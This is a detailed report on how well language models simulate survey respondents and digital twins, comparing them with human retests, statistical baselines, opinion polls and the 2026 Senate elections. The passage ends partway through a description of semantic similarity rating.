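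In March and April 2025, Americans recruited through the survey platform Prolific each read six pairs of life descriptions and answered the question "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" for each pair. Many returned about four weeks later for six more pairs, including one they had already seen. The researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a choice or seemed to be using AI, which left 2,907 people and 29,748 choices. They then weighted the sample to resemble US adults.

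GPT-5.4 received the same pairs of stories, one pair at a time, labeled A and B, with instructions to choose as a person would. In one version it had to answer with a single token, and in the other it reasoned first, at the medium setting. The human results were unpublished at the time, so the model can't have learned them in training.

In the study, people's choices had a correlation of 0.22 with another person's choices, 0.33 with those of GPT-5.4 answering directly, and 0.36 with those of GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Because each story was about equally likely to be chosen, these correlations convert easily into rates of agreement.

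| Prediction of one person's choice | Rate of agreement |
|---|---|
| Another person's choice | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, direct answer | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 68% |
| Whichever life most people chose | about 71% |
| The same person's choice four weeks later | 74% |

### Why another person is an easy benchmark

Always guessing the more popular option beats copying a random person's choice, as in the earlier example where 60 people in 100 preferred option A. With a 70/30 split, the guess is right 70% of the time, while two people picked at random agree only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If a share $p$ of more than half prefers A, the advantage of always saying A is

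$$p - \left[p^2 + (1-p)^2\right] = (1-p)(2p-1)$$

This is positive unless everyone agrees, so a predictor can beat another person's choice without knowing anything about the individual.

The model's answers are less noisy than a person's and may follow the typical American, so Abdel Haq and colleagues warn against concluding that it knows people's preferences better than people do. They then estimate how much each factor matters. People's consistency over four weeks implies that they answer as if at random 30% of the time. Without that noise, an average of 80% of people would prefer the same life in a pair.

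If GPT-5.4 always aimed for the majority's favorite, with the same level of noise, its correlation with people would be 0.38 without reasoning and 0.39 with it. Its actual correlations are lower, and from the gap the researchers estimate that it correctly infers the majority's preference in 86% of pairs without reasoning and 92% with it. Both estimates have standard errors of about 12 points, so neither rules out 100%. The improvement in the raw correlation with reasoning is more certain, at about three times its standard error.

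GPT-5.4 can therefore usually predict which of two unfamiliar lives most Americans would prefer, but this doesn't require knowledge of any individual. Giving the model each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children didn't meaningfully improve the results, and neither did adding their answers to eight questions about attitudes to matters such as work, money and risk.

A regression fitted to people's choices does well on the same task. The researchers' regression used the story templates and the varied details to explain 20% of the variation in those choices, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.45. It had the advantage of learning from human data and of giving probabilities instead of picking one story. GPT-5.4 is more useful when nobody has yet surveyed people about the choices.

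### How much income a longer life is worth

A model could often pick the story most people preferred by recognizing which one sounds happier, so the researchers also estimated trade-offs, such as how much income people would give up for a longer life. They regressed the choices on the differences between the two stories in log income, log age at death and the other details that varied. The coefficient for age at death divided by the coefficient for income measures the value of a longer life in terms of income. Random answers shrink both coefficients by the same proportion, so GPT-5.4 gets no advantage on this ratio from answering less randomly than people do.

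The table gives the model's trade-offs as multiples of people's, calculated from the published coefficients, so 1 is a perfect match.

| Trade-off against income | GPT-5.4, direct | GPT-5.4, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a longer life | 1.45 | 2.27 |
| Cost of hardship at work | 0.69 | 1.75 |

Neither of the trade-offs from direct answers differed significantly from people's. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 valued a longer life at more than twice what people did, a significant difference. The researchers also estimated how much each of the 28 templates was worth apart from the details that varied. GPT-5.4's values explained 84% of the variation in people's values when it answered directly, but 58% when it reasoned.

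Reasoning therefore made the model better at predicting choices and worse at estimating trade-offs. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning focuses the model on a story's most salient features, while people may weigh income against longevity by feeling. A long and comfortable life may also be easier for the model to justify than a high income. The results don't distinguish between these explanations, but they are good evidence that reasoning itself caused the difference, because they compare the same model with and without it.

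Reasoning did bring GPT-5.4's response to the order of the stories closer to people's. When the model answered directly, the order affected its choices about five times as much as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction. With reasoning, the effect was in the same direction as people's and 1.7 times as large.

### Digital twins made from 500 answers

If a few facts about a person don't help, a much longer record might. *Database Report* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes Twin-2K-500, a dataset for building digital twins. The researchers surveyed 2,058 Americans in four waves, which took each person about two and a half hours in total. The questions covered demographics, personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences, well-known experiments on biases, and purchases. The last wave repeated 88 questions, which the researchers left out of the information they gave the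 twins.

Yes-or-no predictions were scored as right or wrong, and predictions on a scale by how close they came. Random guesses scored 59.2% on average, compared with 71.7% for the twins and 81.7% for people's repeated answers. The twins used GPT-4.1-mini, which answers directly. Prompting it to reason lowered the score to 70.4%. Other changes to the prompt, the persona's format or the model gave scores from 67.9% to 71.9%, so the loss from reasoning was small, but there was no sign that reasoning helped.

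On some questions, the twins were much more knowledgeable and sensible than the people they simulated. Nearly 99% of the twins gave the correct number of African countries in the United Nations, compared with about 10% of people. Only 4% of the twins refused a hypothetical vaccine that had a 5% chance of killing them but prevented a flu with a 10% chance of killing them, while about 45% of people refused it. In a task where the best strategy is always to bet on the more likely outcome, every twin used that strategy, compared with about 30% of people.

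For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job. This was a harder test because many of the questions were new, so the models can't have seen their results in training. They compared twins given a person's full record with simpler personas, mostly using GPT-4.1.

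| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving the model hundreds of answers about a person, rather than 14 demographic facts, made no significant difference to its accuracy. It did improve the correlation, which Peng and colleagues calculated across people for each outcome and then averaged. The full record therefore helped the model tell people apart, but only slightly. The researchers consider the twins about as accurate as a survey of ten people for estimating a population's average answer.

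Peng and colleagues group the errors into five distortions. According to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, the twins were not individual enough and relied on stereotypes, answering as an average "woman" instead of a particular one. They were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. Their answers were also more rational than people's, and more favorable towards technology and other people. A familiar experiment could hide some of these problems. People tend to keep whichever option is preselected, and the twins showed this default effect in a classic version of the experiment but not in a new one. The researchers suspect that the models had absorbed published accounts of the classic result.

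### The average answer as a competitor

A twin can seem accurate just by knowing how people usually answer a question. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested this by separating each answer into the average for the question and the person's deviation from it. Let $z_{pi}$ be person $p$'s answer to question $i$, $\hat{z}_{pi}$ the model's prediction and $\bar{z}_i$ the average human answer. The researchers then calculated

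$$R^2 = \mathrm{Corr}^2\left(z_{pi} - \bar{z}_i,\; \hat{z}_{pi} - \bar{z}_i\right)$$

across all people and questions. A model that predicts the average for everyone gets no credit on this measure, though it may score well on ordinary accuracy. The table compares the models with a baseline that predicts the average answer of the other participants.

| Data and model | Model's accuracy | Baseline's accuracy | $R^2$ for deviations |
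|---|---|---|---|
| The 19 new twin studies, GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| Political attitudes in the ANES, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 40 social science experiments, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The baseline did better every time. On Twin-2K-500 it reached 93% of people's retest accuracy, compared with 89% for the twins, so the often-quoted figure of 88% isn't evidence that the twins captured individuals. But this baseline, like the pooled one, needs human answers to the same question. Accuracy also favors predictions near the middle of the scale, so a model that varied its answers realistically would score lower. The $R^2$ figures are more informative, and they are low in all four datasets.

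Using the repeated questions in Twin-2K-500, Ahn and colleagues found that about 61% of the variance in people's deviations was stable over roughly four weeks. The deviations were therefore not mostly random, which would have made low figures unavoidable. A general tendency to answer high or low accounted for 6 of those 61 percentage points, and views on particular questions accounted for the other 55. For example, someone who usually favors public spending might strongly oppose one program. The twins recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%.

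In the new studies, richer personas raised the $R^2$ from 0.1% with no information to 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full record. The results depended on whether the persona's information was relevant to the question, and even a record of hundreds of answers can contain little that is relevant. The Twin-2K-500 twins recovered about a quarter of the question-specific signal on ten questions about a person's support for various policies, but less than 1% on the other 29 questions in that comparison.

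The records contained more information than the models used. A ridge regression, an ordinary statistical method that limits the size of its coefficients, learned from other participants' answers how the records relate to each question. It predicted 9% of the variance in deviations in the new studies and 15% in Twin-2K-500. In tests by Peng and colleagues, a different machine-learning method needed answers from about 180 people to match the twins' average correlation, and with 650 people its correlation still didn't exceed 0.29. A researcher who can survey several hundred people could therefore predict individuals better with ordinary statistics than with a language model, but still not well.

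In the new studies, neither adding chain-of-thought instructions nor using newer models, including the reasoning models GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, improved on GPT-4.1's 4.4%. The newer models scored between 2.2% and 3.4%. Some of GPT-4.1's lead may have come from running it at temperature zero, which removes random variation that would lower a correlation. The newer models also differ from GPT-4.1 in ways other than reasoning.

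A model's answers can become more varied without matching individual people better. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the participants' earlier answers, which raised the spread of its predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But Ahn and colleagues found less of the question-specific signal in those predictions than in the original model's. The fine-tuned model produced more unusual opinions but often assigned them to the wrong people.

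### Predicting one part of a survey from another

Political attitudes should be easier to predict, because someone's views on one issue often suggest their views on another. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a survey of 1,206 people after Taiwan's 2024 election. It gave language models five demographic facts about each person and their answers to 28 questions, then had the models predict their answers to 14 others.

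| Method | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Random forest trained on other respondents | 58.3% |
| Qwen3.5 (27 billion parameters) | 52.1% |
| gpt-oss (120 billion), a reasoning model | 51.3% |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 47.6% |
| Logistic regression on demographics | 47.0% |
| Most common answer | 46.6% |

A random forest predicts by averaging many decision trees, here trained on about 960 other respondents. Ku and colleagues emphasize that the best language model reached roughly 90% of the random forest's accuracy without such examples. Always choosing the most common answer to a question reaches 80% of that accuracy without any information about the person. The language models could have followed this rule too, because their prompts included the overall distribution of answers to each question. Qwen3.5 was 5.5 points more accurate than the rule, and the random forest was 11.7 points more accurate.

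The models did best where party loyalty largely determines the answer. They averaged 67% on the question of which party would best improve welfare, slightly more than the random forest. They averaged 23% on a scale from independence to unification with China, compared with the random forest's 56%. The researchers suggest that this scale combines several attitudes in a way that is hard to infer from other answers, and that safety training may also make models hedge.

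The reasoning model was the largest of the three but did not perform best. This is weak evidence about reasoning, because the three models come from different developers. The test of life stories is much better evidence, because it used one model and changed only how it answered.

### Samples that leave people out

Predicting each person may be unnecessary if the simulated group contains the same kinds of people as the real one. Kumagae and Kaneko measured this by treating a person's answers to 100 questions as a single point. For each human respondent, they found the simulated respondent with the most similar answers. They then took the distance that 95% of the human respondents fell within and divided it by the same figure for distances between people:

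$$\mathrm{RCG} = \frac{d^{95}_{\text{people} \to \text{simulated}}}{d^{95}_{\text{people} \to \text{other people}}}$$

This measure, which the researchers call the respondent coverage gap, is about 1 when the simulated sample covers the population as well as a second human sample would, and higher when the simulated sample leaves some people without a close match. They calculated it within demographic groups and then averaged the results, using the US part of the World Values Survey and the 2024 ANES.

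| Source of simulated respondents | World Values Survey | ANES |
|---|---|---|
| A second sample of people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Human totals, with each answer drawn independently | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |

All six language models did worse than a program that copied the totals for each question and ignored every link between questions. Much of the problem was that the models got the totals wrong. When the researchers corrected those totals to match people's, the models did better than that program but still worse than the copula. This suggests the models had learned something about which opinions go together, though less than simple statistics could extract from the human data. The statistical baselines had an advantage because they used answers from the same people the researchers tested them on.

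Generating more respondents helped little. The three models tested with 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 people still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13, while the gap for independent answers fell to 1.00.

An earlier measure of correlations would not have detected this. It gave the independent answers 0.994 on the World Values Survey, where two halves of the human sample scored 0.995. Kumagae and Kaneko prove that the measure doesn't change when answers to each question are shuffled among people in the same demographic group. If all 100 people in the tax and spending example belonged to one group, the measure couldn't distinguish the real survey from the simulation with the opposite correlation.

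Raising the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4-nano reduced its coverage gap, mostly between no reasoning and the low setting. At the high setting on the ANES, it did very slightly better than independent answers but worse than the copula. More reasoning also moved both this model and gpt-oss-20b towards contraction, in which simulated respondents stay close to some real people but leave others uncovered. Reasoning may remove combinations of answers that hardly anyone gives without adding the unusual ones that some people do give.

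### Whether a questionnaire still measures its traits

Psychologists often measure a trait, such as engagement with work, by asking many related questions. Someone who agrees with one should tend to agree with the others. Researchers use these correlations to find the questionnaire's factor structure, the small number of traits behind the answers. If simulated answers lack this structure, researchers can't use them to check whether a new questionnaire works.

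*Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested 47 text-generating language models on a 68-question survey of 263 Lithuanian employees. Each model simulated the answers of 100 of them, using profiles that gave facts such as age, education and job. The researchers calculated the correlation between every pair of questions in the human data and in the simulated data, then correlated the two sets of 2,278 correlations. They combined the result with measures of the answer distributions, the questionnaire's internal consistency and the relations between traits and groups.

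| Source of answers | Match with correlations | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| The same 100 people | 0.92 | 0.886 |
| Gaussian copula fitted to the other 163 people | 0.81 | 0.824 |
| Best model overall (MiniMax M3) | 0.76 | 0.813 |
| Median of the 47 models | 0.73 | 0.695 |
| Worst model overall (GPT-6.1 Sol) | 0.45 | 0.510 |

The best model roughly matched the copula, but the overall score is too noisy to show that it matched real people. When the researchers scored everything against just the 100 people, another 100 real employees averaged 0.79, and eight models scored higher. MiniMax M3's lead in the main ranking also depended on how well it reproduced a single statistical path, from attitudes through engagement to job performance, and two samples of 100 real people didn't agree well on that path.

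Newer models did not simulate people better. In five of ten product lines, the latest release scored significantly lower than an earlier one, and no latest release scored significantly higher. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė ran the models with minimal reasoning, so the audit can't show whether a model such as GPT-6.1 Sol would have done better with more.

The profiles were also uninformative. A regression on the profile facts, fitted to the other 163 people, predicted individual answers only 1% better than the overall answer frequencies did. No model could be expected to learn much about a particular employee from these profiles, so the researchers recommend judging simulations based on them as samples rather than as individuals.

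### Answering the whole questionnaire at once

A model can keep its answers consistent only if it has access to its earlier ones. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tested 14 "decision models", a new kind of language model that gives a probability for every answer option without writing text. When they drew each answer at random from these probabilities, the totals came much closer to people's than when they rounded the average to a single answer. But for every model, the correlations between answers matched people's less closely, because the draws for different questions were independent.

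Most text-generating models reproduced the correlations better than any of the decision models did. They wrote all 68 answers in one reply, so later answers could depend on earlier ones. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Luna in both forms, and its match with the human correlations was 0.57 when it wrote text and 0.34 when it gave probabilities. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two versions received different prompts and may not use the same underlying model. In a more direct comparison, Kumagae and Kaneko showed models all of a simulated person's earlier answers instead of the usual maximum of three, which reduced the coverage gap for all six models on both surveys.

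Lam and colleagues' comparison of "fast" and "slow" sampling supports the same conclusion. They found the slow method, which clears the model's memory after every few questions, in 66 of 75 preprints. Researchers use it partly to prevent earlier questions from influencing later answers. In Lam and colleagues' simulation of Singapore's part of the World Values Survey, GPT-5.4 matched people at least as well with the fast method, answering the whole questionnaire in one reply. This also took about 3 seconds per simulated person instead of 20. The fast method is closer to a real interview in this respect, because people remember earlier questions.

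Even so, neither method reproduced the links between people's opinions. The researchers applied multiple correspondence analysis to answers to eight questions about immigration and 19 about whether various actions are ever justifiable. This technique produces a map on which two answers are close together if the same people tend to give both. They then used Procrustes analysis, which lays one map over another as closely as possible and measures the remaining differences. GPT-5.4's averages were moderately good, but its maps had little in common with the map of human answers.

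## Tests against opinion polls and elections

A model that simulates an old survey may just be repeating published results. GPT-3's estimate of the 2016 vote had this weakness. So did a 2024 simulation of the 2020 election, cited in *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025), whose state results correlated with the real ones at over 0.9. Pollsters can avoid the problem by asking about events that happened after the model's training, or by recording a forecast before an election. These tests also include questions that nobody has polled before, which clients have the most reason to pay for. But pollsters tend to change the model, the prompt and the personas all at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused a better or worse result.

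### Pew's digital twins

A September 2026 Pew Research Center study by Chapekis and colleagues compared simulated surveys with high-quality polls of real people. Each simulated respondent was a digital twin based on a profile. The chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* reports that the twins estimated overall opinion poorly, exaggerated the differences between demographic groups, and made some answers look nearly universal.

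The model would produce both faults if it gave every twin the most likely answer for its profile. This would widen the gaps between groups on questions that divide them, and make answers nearly unanimous on questions where most people in every group lean the same way.

The twins were especially inaccurate for Republicans and Black adults. Sampling noise might explain some of the extra error for Black adults, but not for Republicans, who make up a large part of any US sample.

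In May 2026, Pew Research Center acknowledged that AI may come to imitate people's answers more accurately, but described asking real people as a core principle of polling. Pew has a stake in the question, since its reputation depends on interviewing people. Its surveys are a good benchmark for simulations because it recruits respondents from a list of US home addresses. In opt-in surveys, which anyone can sign up for, some of the "human" answers may come from bots. Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, warns that fake respondents particularly distort the figures for young and Hispanic adults. If a simulation disagrees with an opt-in survey about young people, the error may therefore be in the survey.

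### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

The survey company Verasight has run similar tests since 2025. It sells access to human respondents, so it benefits if simulated ones look bad. However, it publishes its prompts and many of its detailed results, including some that favor simulation.

Morris first tested OpenAI models on 1,500 Americans whom Verasight had surveyed in June 2025. He gave the models a short persona for each person and asked how that person would most likely answer. The average error (the gap between the simulated and human shares, averaged over the answer options) ranged from 4 to 23 percentage points depending on the model. GPT-4o-mini did best. It estimated Donald Trump's job approval at 39%, compared with 42% in the real survey.

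He then asked about a proposal to limit local zoning rules to let developers build more homes. Among people, 28% supported the limits, 43% preferred to keep the rules unchanged and 29% didn't know. In the simulation, 59% supported the limits, 41% preferred to keep the rules unchanged and there were no "don't know" answers. A housing campaign that relied on the simulation would have wrongly believed that most people supported the proposal.

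Later tests used newer models and different methods, but the gap between familiar and unfamiliar questions remained.

| Test | Model | Smaller error (points) | Larger error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-4o-mini | Trump approval: 4 | Zoning: 21 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | Vote for Congress: under 1 | Immigration: 11.3 |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 | Politics: 12.1 | Health care: 23.4 |
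| June 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Vote for Congress: 1.8 | Awareness of US strikes in Venezuela: 12.8 |

The September test comes from *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2025). For the January test, reported in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (2026), Morris and Leff invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions, then put the questions to 2,000 people and their simulated counterparts. On 52 questions that allowed a single answer, the average error was 14.5 points. The error was 3.4 points on whether capitalism is working for the average American, but 33 points on whether employers respect online degrees as much as traditional ones. Knowing a person's party helps a lot in predicting their answer about capitalism, but very little in predicting their answer about online degrees.

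The model did so badly on questions that allowed several answers that Morris and Leff left them out of the main results. One asked which animals people could defeat unarmed, with options from a house cat to a velociraptor. Across all the multiple-answer questions, the model never chose 24 of the 77 options, including one that 40% of people had picked. It also did poorly on consumer products. In Morris and Leff's *Synthetic Sampling Report for Market Research*, its errors averaged 19.8 points, and it greatly overestimated coffee drinking.

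### The strongest version

In June 2026, Verasight published its most serious attempt to make the method work. The researchers drew 1,000 adult citizens from census records and used regressions on about 15,000 Verasight interviews to predict each person's party, ideology, past vote, view of their own finances and source of news. They then asked GPT-5.4 how likely each persona was to choose each answer to 16 questions. The average error fell to 6.6 points. On Trump's approval and the vote for Congress, the simulation was about as close to the real poll as a second poll of 1,000 people would have been.

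Averaging the error over the answer options makes long questions look easier than they are. For a question with $K$ options,

$$\text{average error} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i |p_i - q_i| = \frac{2\,\mathrm{TV}(p,q)}{K}$$

The simulation's average error per answer option was 9.2 points on the deportation question, which had three options, and 6.1 points on the tax increase question, which had six. But measured by total variation distance, the simulation was further from people's answers on the tax increase (0.18) than on deportation (0.14). The average distance over all 16 questions was 0.14.

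Verasight attributes some of the failures to events that happened after GPT-5.4's training, such as the strikes in Venezuela. That may not be the main reason, because the error was only 4.6 points on another question about a recent event, which asked whether military operations in Iran were a good use of taxpayers' money. People's views of a president's war tend to follow party lines, whereas the Venezuela question asked how much they had heard about the strikes. The model may be able to simulate answers about news it has never seen if a persona's party predicts the answer well.

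Ordinary statistics might do just as well on those questions. Verasight reports that party, ideology and past vote explain over 95% of the variation in presidential approval and in the vote for Congress. The personas got these traits from regressions on the same interviews that supplied the human results, although GPT-5.4 was never given those results. A regression could have predicted approval from the interviews without the language model. Collecting the interviews would also cost roughly $65,000 to $70,000, so this version of the method is not a cheap replacement for surveying people.

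Verasight also estimated how much of the error came from the language model. The regressions missed the real distribution of the personas' traits by 3.6 points on average, so the researchers attributed the remaining 3.0 of the 6.6 points to GPT-5.4. This subtraction assumes that the two errors always add up. If they were independent, their squares would roughly add instead, and the model's part would be $\sqrt{6.6^2 - 3.6^2}$, or about 5.5 points.

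### Groups pushed apart or pulled together

In the first Verasight test, as in Pew's, the simulated answers exaggerated a group's leaning. They had 85% of Black adults disapproving of Trump, compared with 70% in the survey. In the June 2026 test, the simulated answers instead understated partisan leanings, placing Democrats not far enough to the left and Republicans not far enough to the right. The average error was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. These errors partly cancelled in the national totals, so the overall error was lower, at 6.6 points. Pew, by contrast, found Republicans harder to simulate than Democrats.

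The way Verasight asked for answers probably explains much of the change. In 2025, Morris asked for each persona's single most likely answer, which turns a strong tendency into a certainty. In 2026, the model gave a probability for every answer, so a Republican persona could count as 80% in favor and 20% against. Cautious probabilities pull every group's results towards the middle. The 2025 method could therefore overstate how divided the parties are on an issue, while the 2026 method could understate it.

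### Newer models, more personas and real answers

Increasing the number of simulated personas from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Most of the error was bias, which extra personas don't reduce.

GPT-5.4 did no better overall than its smaller version, GPT-5.4-mini. Combining GPT with Claude left the error about the same, so models from different companies seem to make similar mistakes. Adding current news to the prompt made most answers worse. GPT-5.4 applied the news summary to every persona, which removed the differences between them. Asking the model directly for the whole population's answers, then shifting the personas' total halfway towards that estimate, worked better. The gains were largest on difficult questions about recent events.

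In the one test where Morris added other people's real answers to the prompt, the error rose from 4 points to 6. He included 50 randomly chosen respondents with their answers to the same question the model was asked. With true approval at 42%, the share approving in a sample of 50 has a standard error of 7 points, which is larger than the model's error without those answers. If every persona was shown the same 50 people, the model may have copied that sample's sampling error.

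Giving the model each person's answers to other questions had mixed effects. When Morris and colleagues told GPT-5 whether each person approved of Trump's tariffs, along with their voting record, its estimate of the vote for Congress was accurate to within a point. But the same setup was the least accurate of the four they tried when estimating Trump's approval. In the market research test, adding facts about each person's related habits reduced some errors, but not enough to make the results usable.

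The error on Trump's approval roughly halved between the first test and the June 2026 one. Verasight also changed the model, the source of the personas, the facts in them, the form of the answer and the instructions between the two tests. GPT-5.4's training data runs later than GPT-4o-mini's, so it may have included more polls about Trump's second term. The improvement can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

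### What the polls show about reasoning

A footnote in Morris's first report mentions that two reasoning models, o3 and GPT-5, did worse than GPT-4o-mini. This is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning. The footnote gives no figures, and the September report describes GPT-5's result in the same test as "negligible increases in performance". The two models also differ from GPT-4o-mini in size, age and training.

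The September test added both voting records and what Morris and colleagues call chain-of-thought prompting. They told the models to consider each of the persona's traits and to "Report your reasoning to yourself step by step", but also to return only the text of the answer. GPT-4o, one of the two models, has no hidden reasoning, so if it returned only the answer, it couldn't have written any steps. The prompt resembles the silent reasoning prompt that Jang and colleagues tried on the same model. On Trump's approval, all three new setups were less accurate than the original, and a different setup did best on each of the three questions.

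The June 2026 test has the clearest result in favor of reasoning. Its prompt asked GPT-5.4 to consider the persona's party and ideology, past vote, demographics, and interest in the news, then write two or three sentences of analysis before answering all 16 questions. According to Verasight, step-by-step reasoning reduced the average error from about 8.0 points to 6.7, more than any other change. The researchers think it kept the persona relevant throughout a long list of questions, which fits the idea that a chain of thought helps a model apply a persona. Because the model was stating probabilities, there was also little room for its answers to become less varied.

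But the steps in the prompt also gave GPT-5.4 information about people, namely that many Americans have never considered topics such as statehood for Washington, DC, and that "Don't know" should often be the most likely answer for people who pay little attention to politics. Elsewhere the prompt suggested a range of 18% to 35% for such answers. Missing "don't know" answers had been one of the worst faults of the first test, so this advice, rather than the reasoning, may explain some of the improvement. Testing a prompt that keeps the advice but doesn't ask for the steps would separate the two effects.

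A gain of 1.3 points is also small compared with the effects other prompt changes can have. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that reordering the information in a prompt could shift a survey's overall result by ten points or more.

Pew compared low, medium and high reasoning settings and found little difference in the match rate. This is a cleaner test of reasoning because it changed the reasoning budget and not the advice in the prompt. Together, the two results suggest that telling a model what to consider can help somewhat, and that letting it think longer about the same profile does little.

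### The 2026 Senate elections

Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* used OpenAI's GPT-6-sol to forecast 14 competitive races. The researchers froze the forecasts five weeks before the November 2026 vote, so the results couldn't have influenced the model's answers. For each state, they drew 1,000 personas from a table of 21 million combinations of traits, which they had adjusted to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures for party identification. GPT-6-sol then gave the probability that each persona would vote for each party.

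The table compares the forecasts with averages of real polls from the same day, using preliminary returns from two days after the election.

| Measure | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error on the margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

These errors are in the margin between the candidates, so they are about twice as large as the errors in each candidate's share and aren't directly comparable with the figures from Verasight's other tests.

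The root mean square error combines a lean that all the races share with the scatter of individual races around it:

$$\mathrm{RMSE}^2 = \text{lean}^2 + \text{scatter}^2$$

The scatter is $\sqrt{8.3^2 - 5.7^2}$, or 6.0 points, for the simulated voters and $\sqrt{6.4^2 - 3.8^2}$, or 5.1 points, for the polls. The simulation therefore showed which states were more Republican than others nearly as well as the polls did, and about two-thirds of its disadvantage in squared error came from its larger shared lean.

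The result is less certain than 14 races might suggest, because a national lean is close to a single observation and could favor the simulation in another year. If the two sets of errors were independent, a difference in scatter this size would easily arise by chance. The number of correct winners is even weaker evidence, since coin flips would get at least nine of the 14 right about a fifth of the time. Verasight's conclusion that the simulation failed to beat the polls holds for 2026, but one election can't show that the simulation will usually do worse.

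The lean may come from the 2024 data used to set up the personas. A simulation in which people vote much as they did last time will miss a swing away from the party that won. The largest errors were among young voters, independents who lean to neither party and people who hadn't voted in 2024, the groups whose choices are hardest to infer from the previous election. The simulated voters got the direction of most differences between groups right (the correlation with CNN's Voter Poll was 0.79) but made those differences too small, as in the June test.

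Much of the simulation's information about the states came from election results rather than from GPT-6-sol. The natural way to test the model's own contribution is therefore to compare the simulation with a forecast that shifts each state's 2024 vote by the change in national party identification. The Senate test also does not measure the effect of reasoning, which would have required a second set of forecasts from the same model and personas at a different reasoning setting, frozen on the same day.

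Elections have a definite result, but they test more than opinion. Both the polls and the simulation had to allow for five weeks of campaigning and for who would turn out, and Dimock points out that people are bad at predicting whether they will vote. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, Recht (2026) distinguishes a forecast, which can use any model that works, from a measurement of what people think. So simulated voters could become useful for forecasting elections without becoming a way to measure opinion on zoning. Verasight has also simulated answers to several questions from the 2026 Cooperative Election Study, an academic survey that was still unpublished. That comparison will extend the test beyond vote choice.

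An academic study of the same midterms, *Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026), tested whether language-model personas could mimic the people who answer pre-election polls.

### Figures from companies that sell simulated polls

Companies that sell simulated respondents publish much better figures. StatSocial's *The proof behind the panel*, a brochure for its digital twins, reports an average error of 3.3 points across more than 40 studies, compared with 5 to 6 points for typical opt-in panels. For the 2024 presidential election, it reports 49.2% for Trump and 49.1% for Kamala Harris. The actual shares were 49.9% and 48.4%, so each estimate is off by 0.7 points and Trump's lead is off by 1.4.

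An error that small would be impressive in a forecast made before the vote, but much less so in a simulation run afterwards, when the known result could also guide the choice of settings. The same applies to the 40 studies if their benchmarks were already published. The average error also depends on which questions are tested. Verasight's June 2026 simulation had an error below 3.3 points on only two of its 16 questions, Trump's approval and the vote for Congress. A company that tested mostly questions like those could report a similar average without having a better method.

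Axios covered a simulated survey much like any other poll, according to 50+1, a poll aggregator that excludes simulated results. The simulation company Aaru produced the survey, which was about maternal health, for the organization Heartland Forward. In it, 88% of simulated Americans considered maternal deaths a serious problem, and 43.6% knew that the US has a higher rate than similar countries. The second figure is especially suspect because it estimates what people know, and simulated respondents can answer factual questions far more accurately than real people, as Toubia and colleagues' digital twins did.

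## Other ways to raise fidelity: answer format and training on human data

Added reasoning has changed fidelity only a little in most controlled tests. Researchers have had larger gains from converting a model's written reactions into ratings and from training the model on people's answers. Some have also trained models to reason by rewarding them when their chain of thought leads to the answer a person gave. Reasoning is most likely to help in these models because they learn it by predicting people's answers, whereas most reasoning models learned it by solving problems.

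### Turning a written reaction into a rating

A model asked for a number from 1 to 5 tends to give the same cautious number almost every time. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) used a method they call semantic similarity rating, which lets the model answer in words and then converts the words into a distribution.

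The researchers give the model a persona and a picture of a product idea, then ask how likely it is to buy the product. The model writes a short reply, such as "I'd probably buy it." An embedding model, which is a separate program, turns the reply into a vector, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It does the same for five reference statements, one for each point on the scale. The similarity between the reply's vector $v_t$ and the vector $v_r$ of the statement for rating $r$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

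$$\gamma_r = \frac{v_t \cdot v_r}{|v_t|\,|v_r|}$$

All five statements are about buying the same thing, so their similarities to the reply differ very little. The researchers therefore subtract the lowest similarity and rescale the rest to add up to 1:

$$p_r = \frac{\gamma_r - \gamma_{\min}}{\sum_k (\gamma_k - \gamma_{\min})}$$

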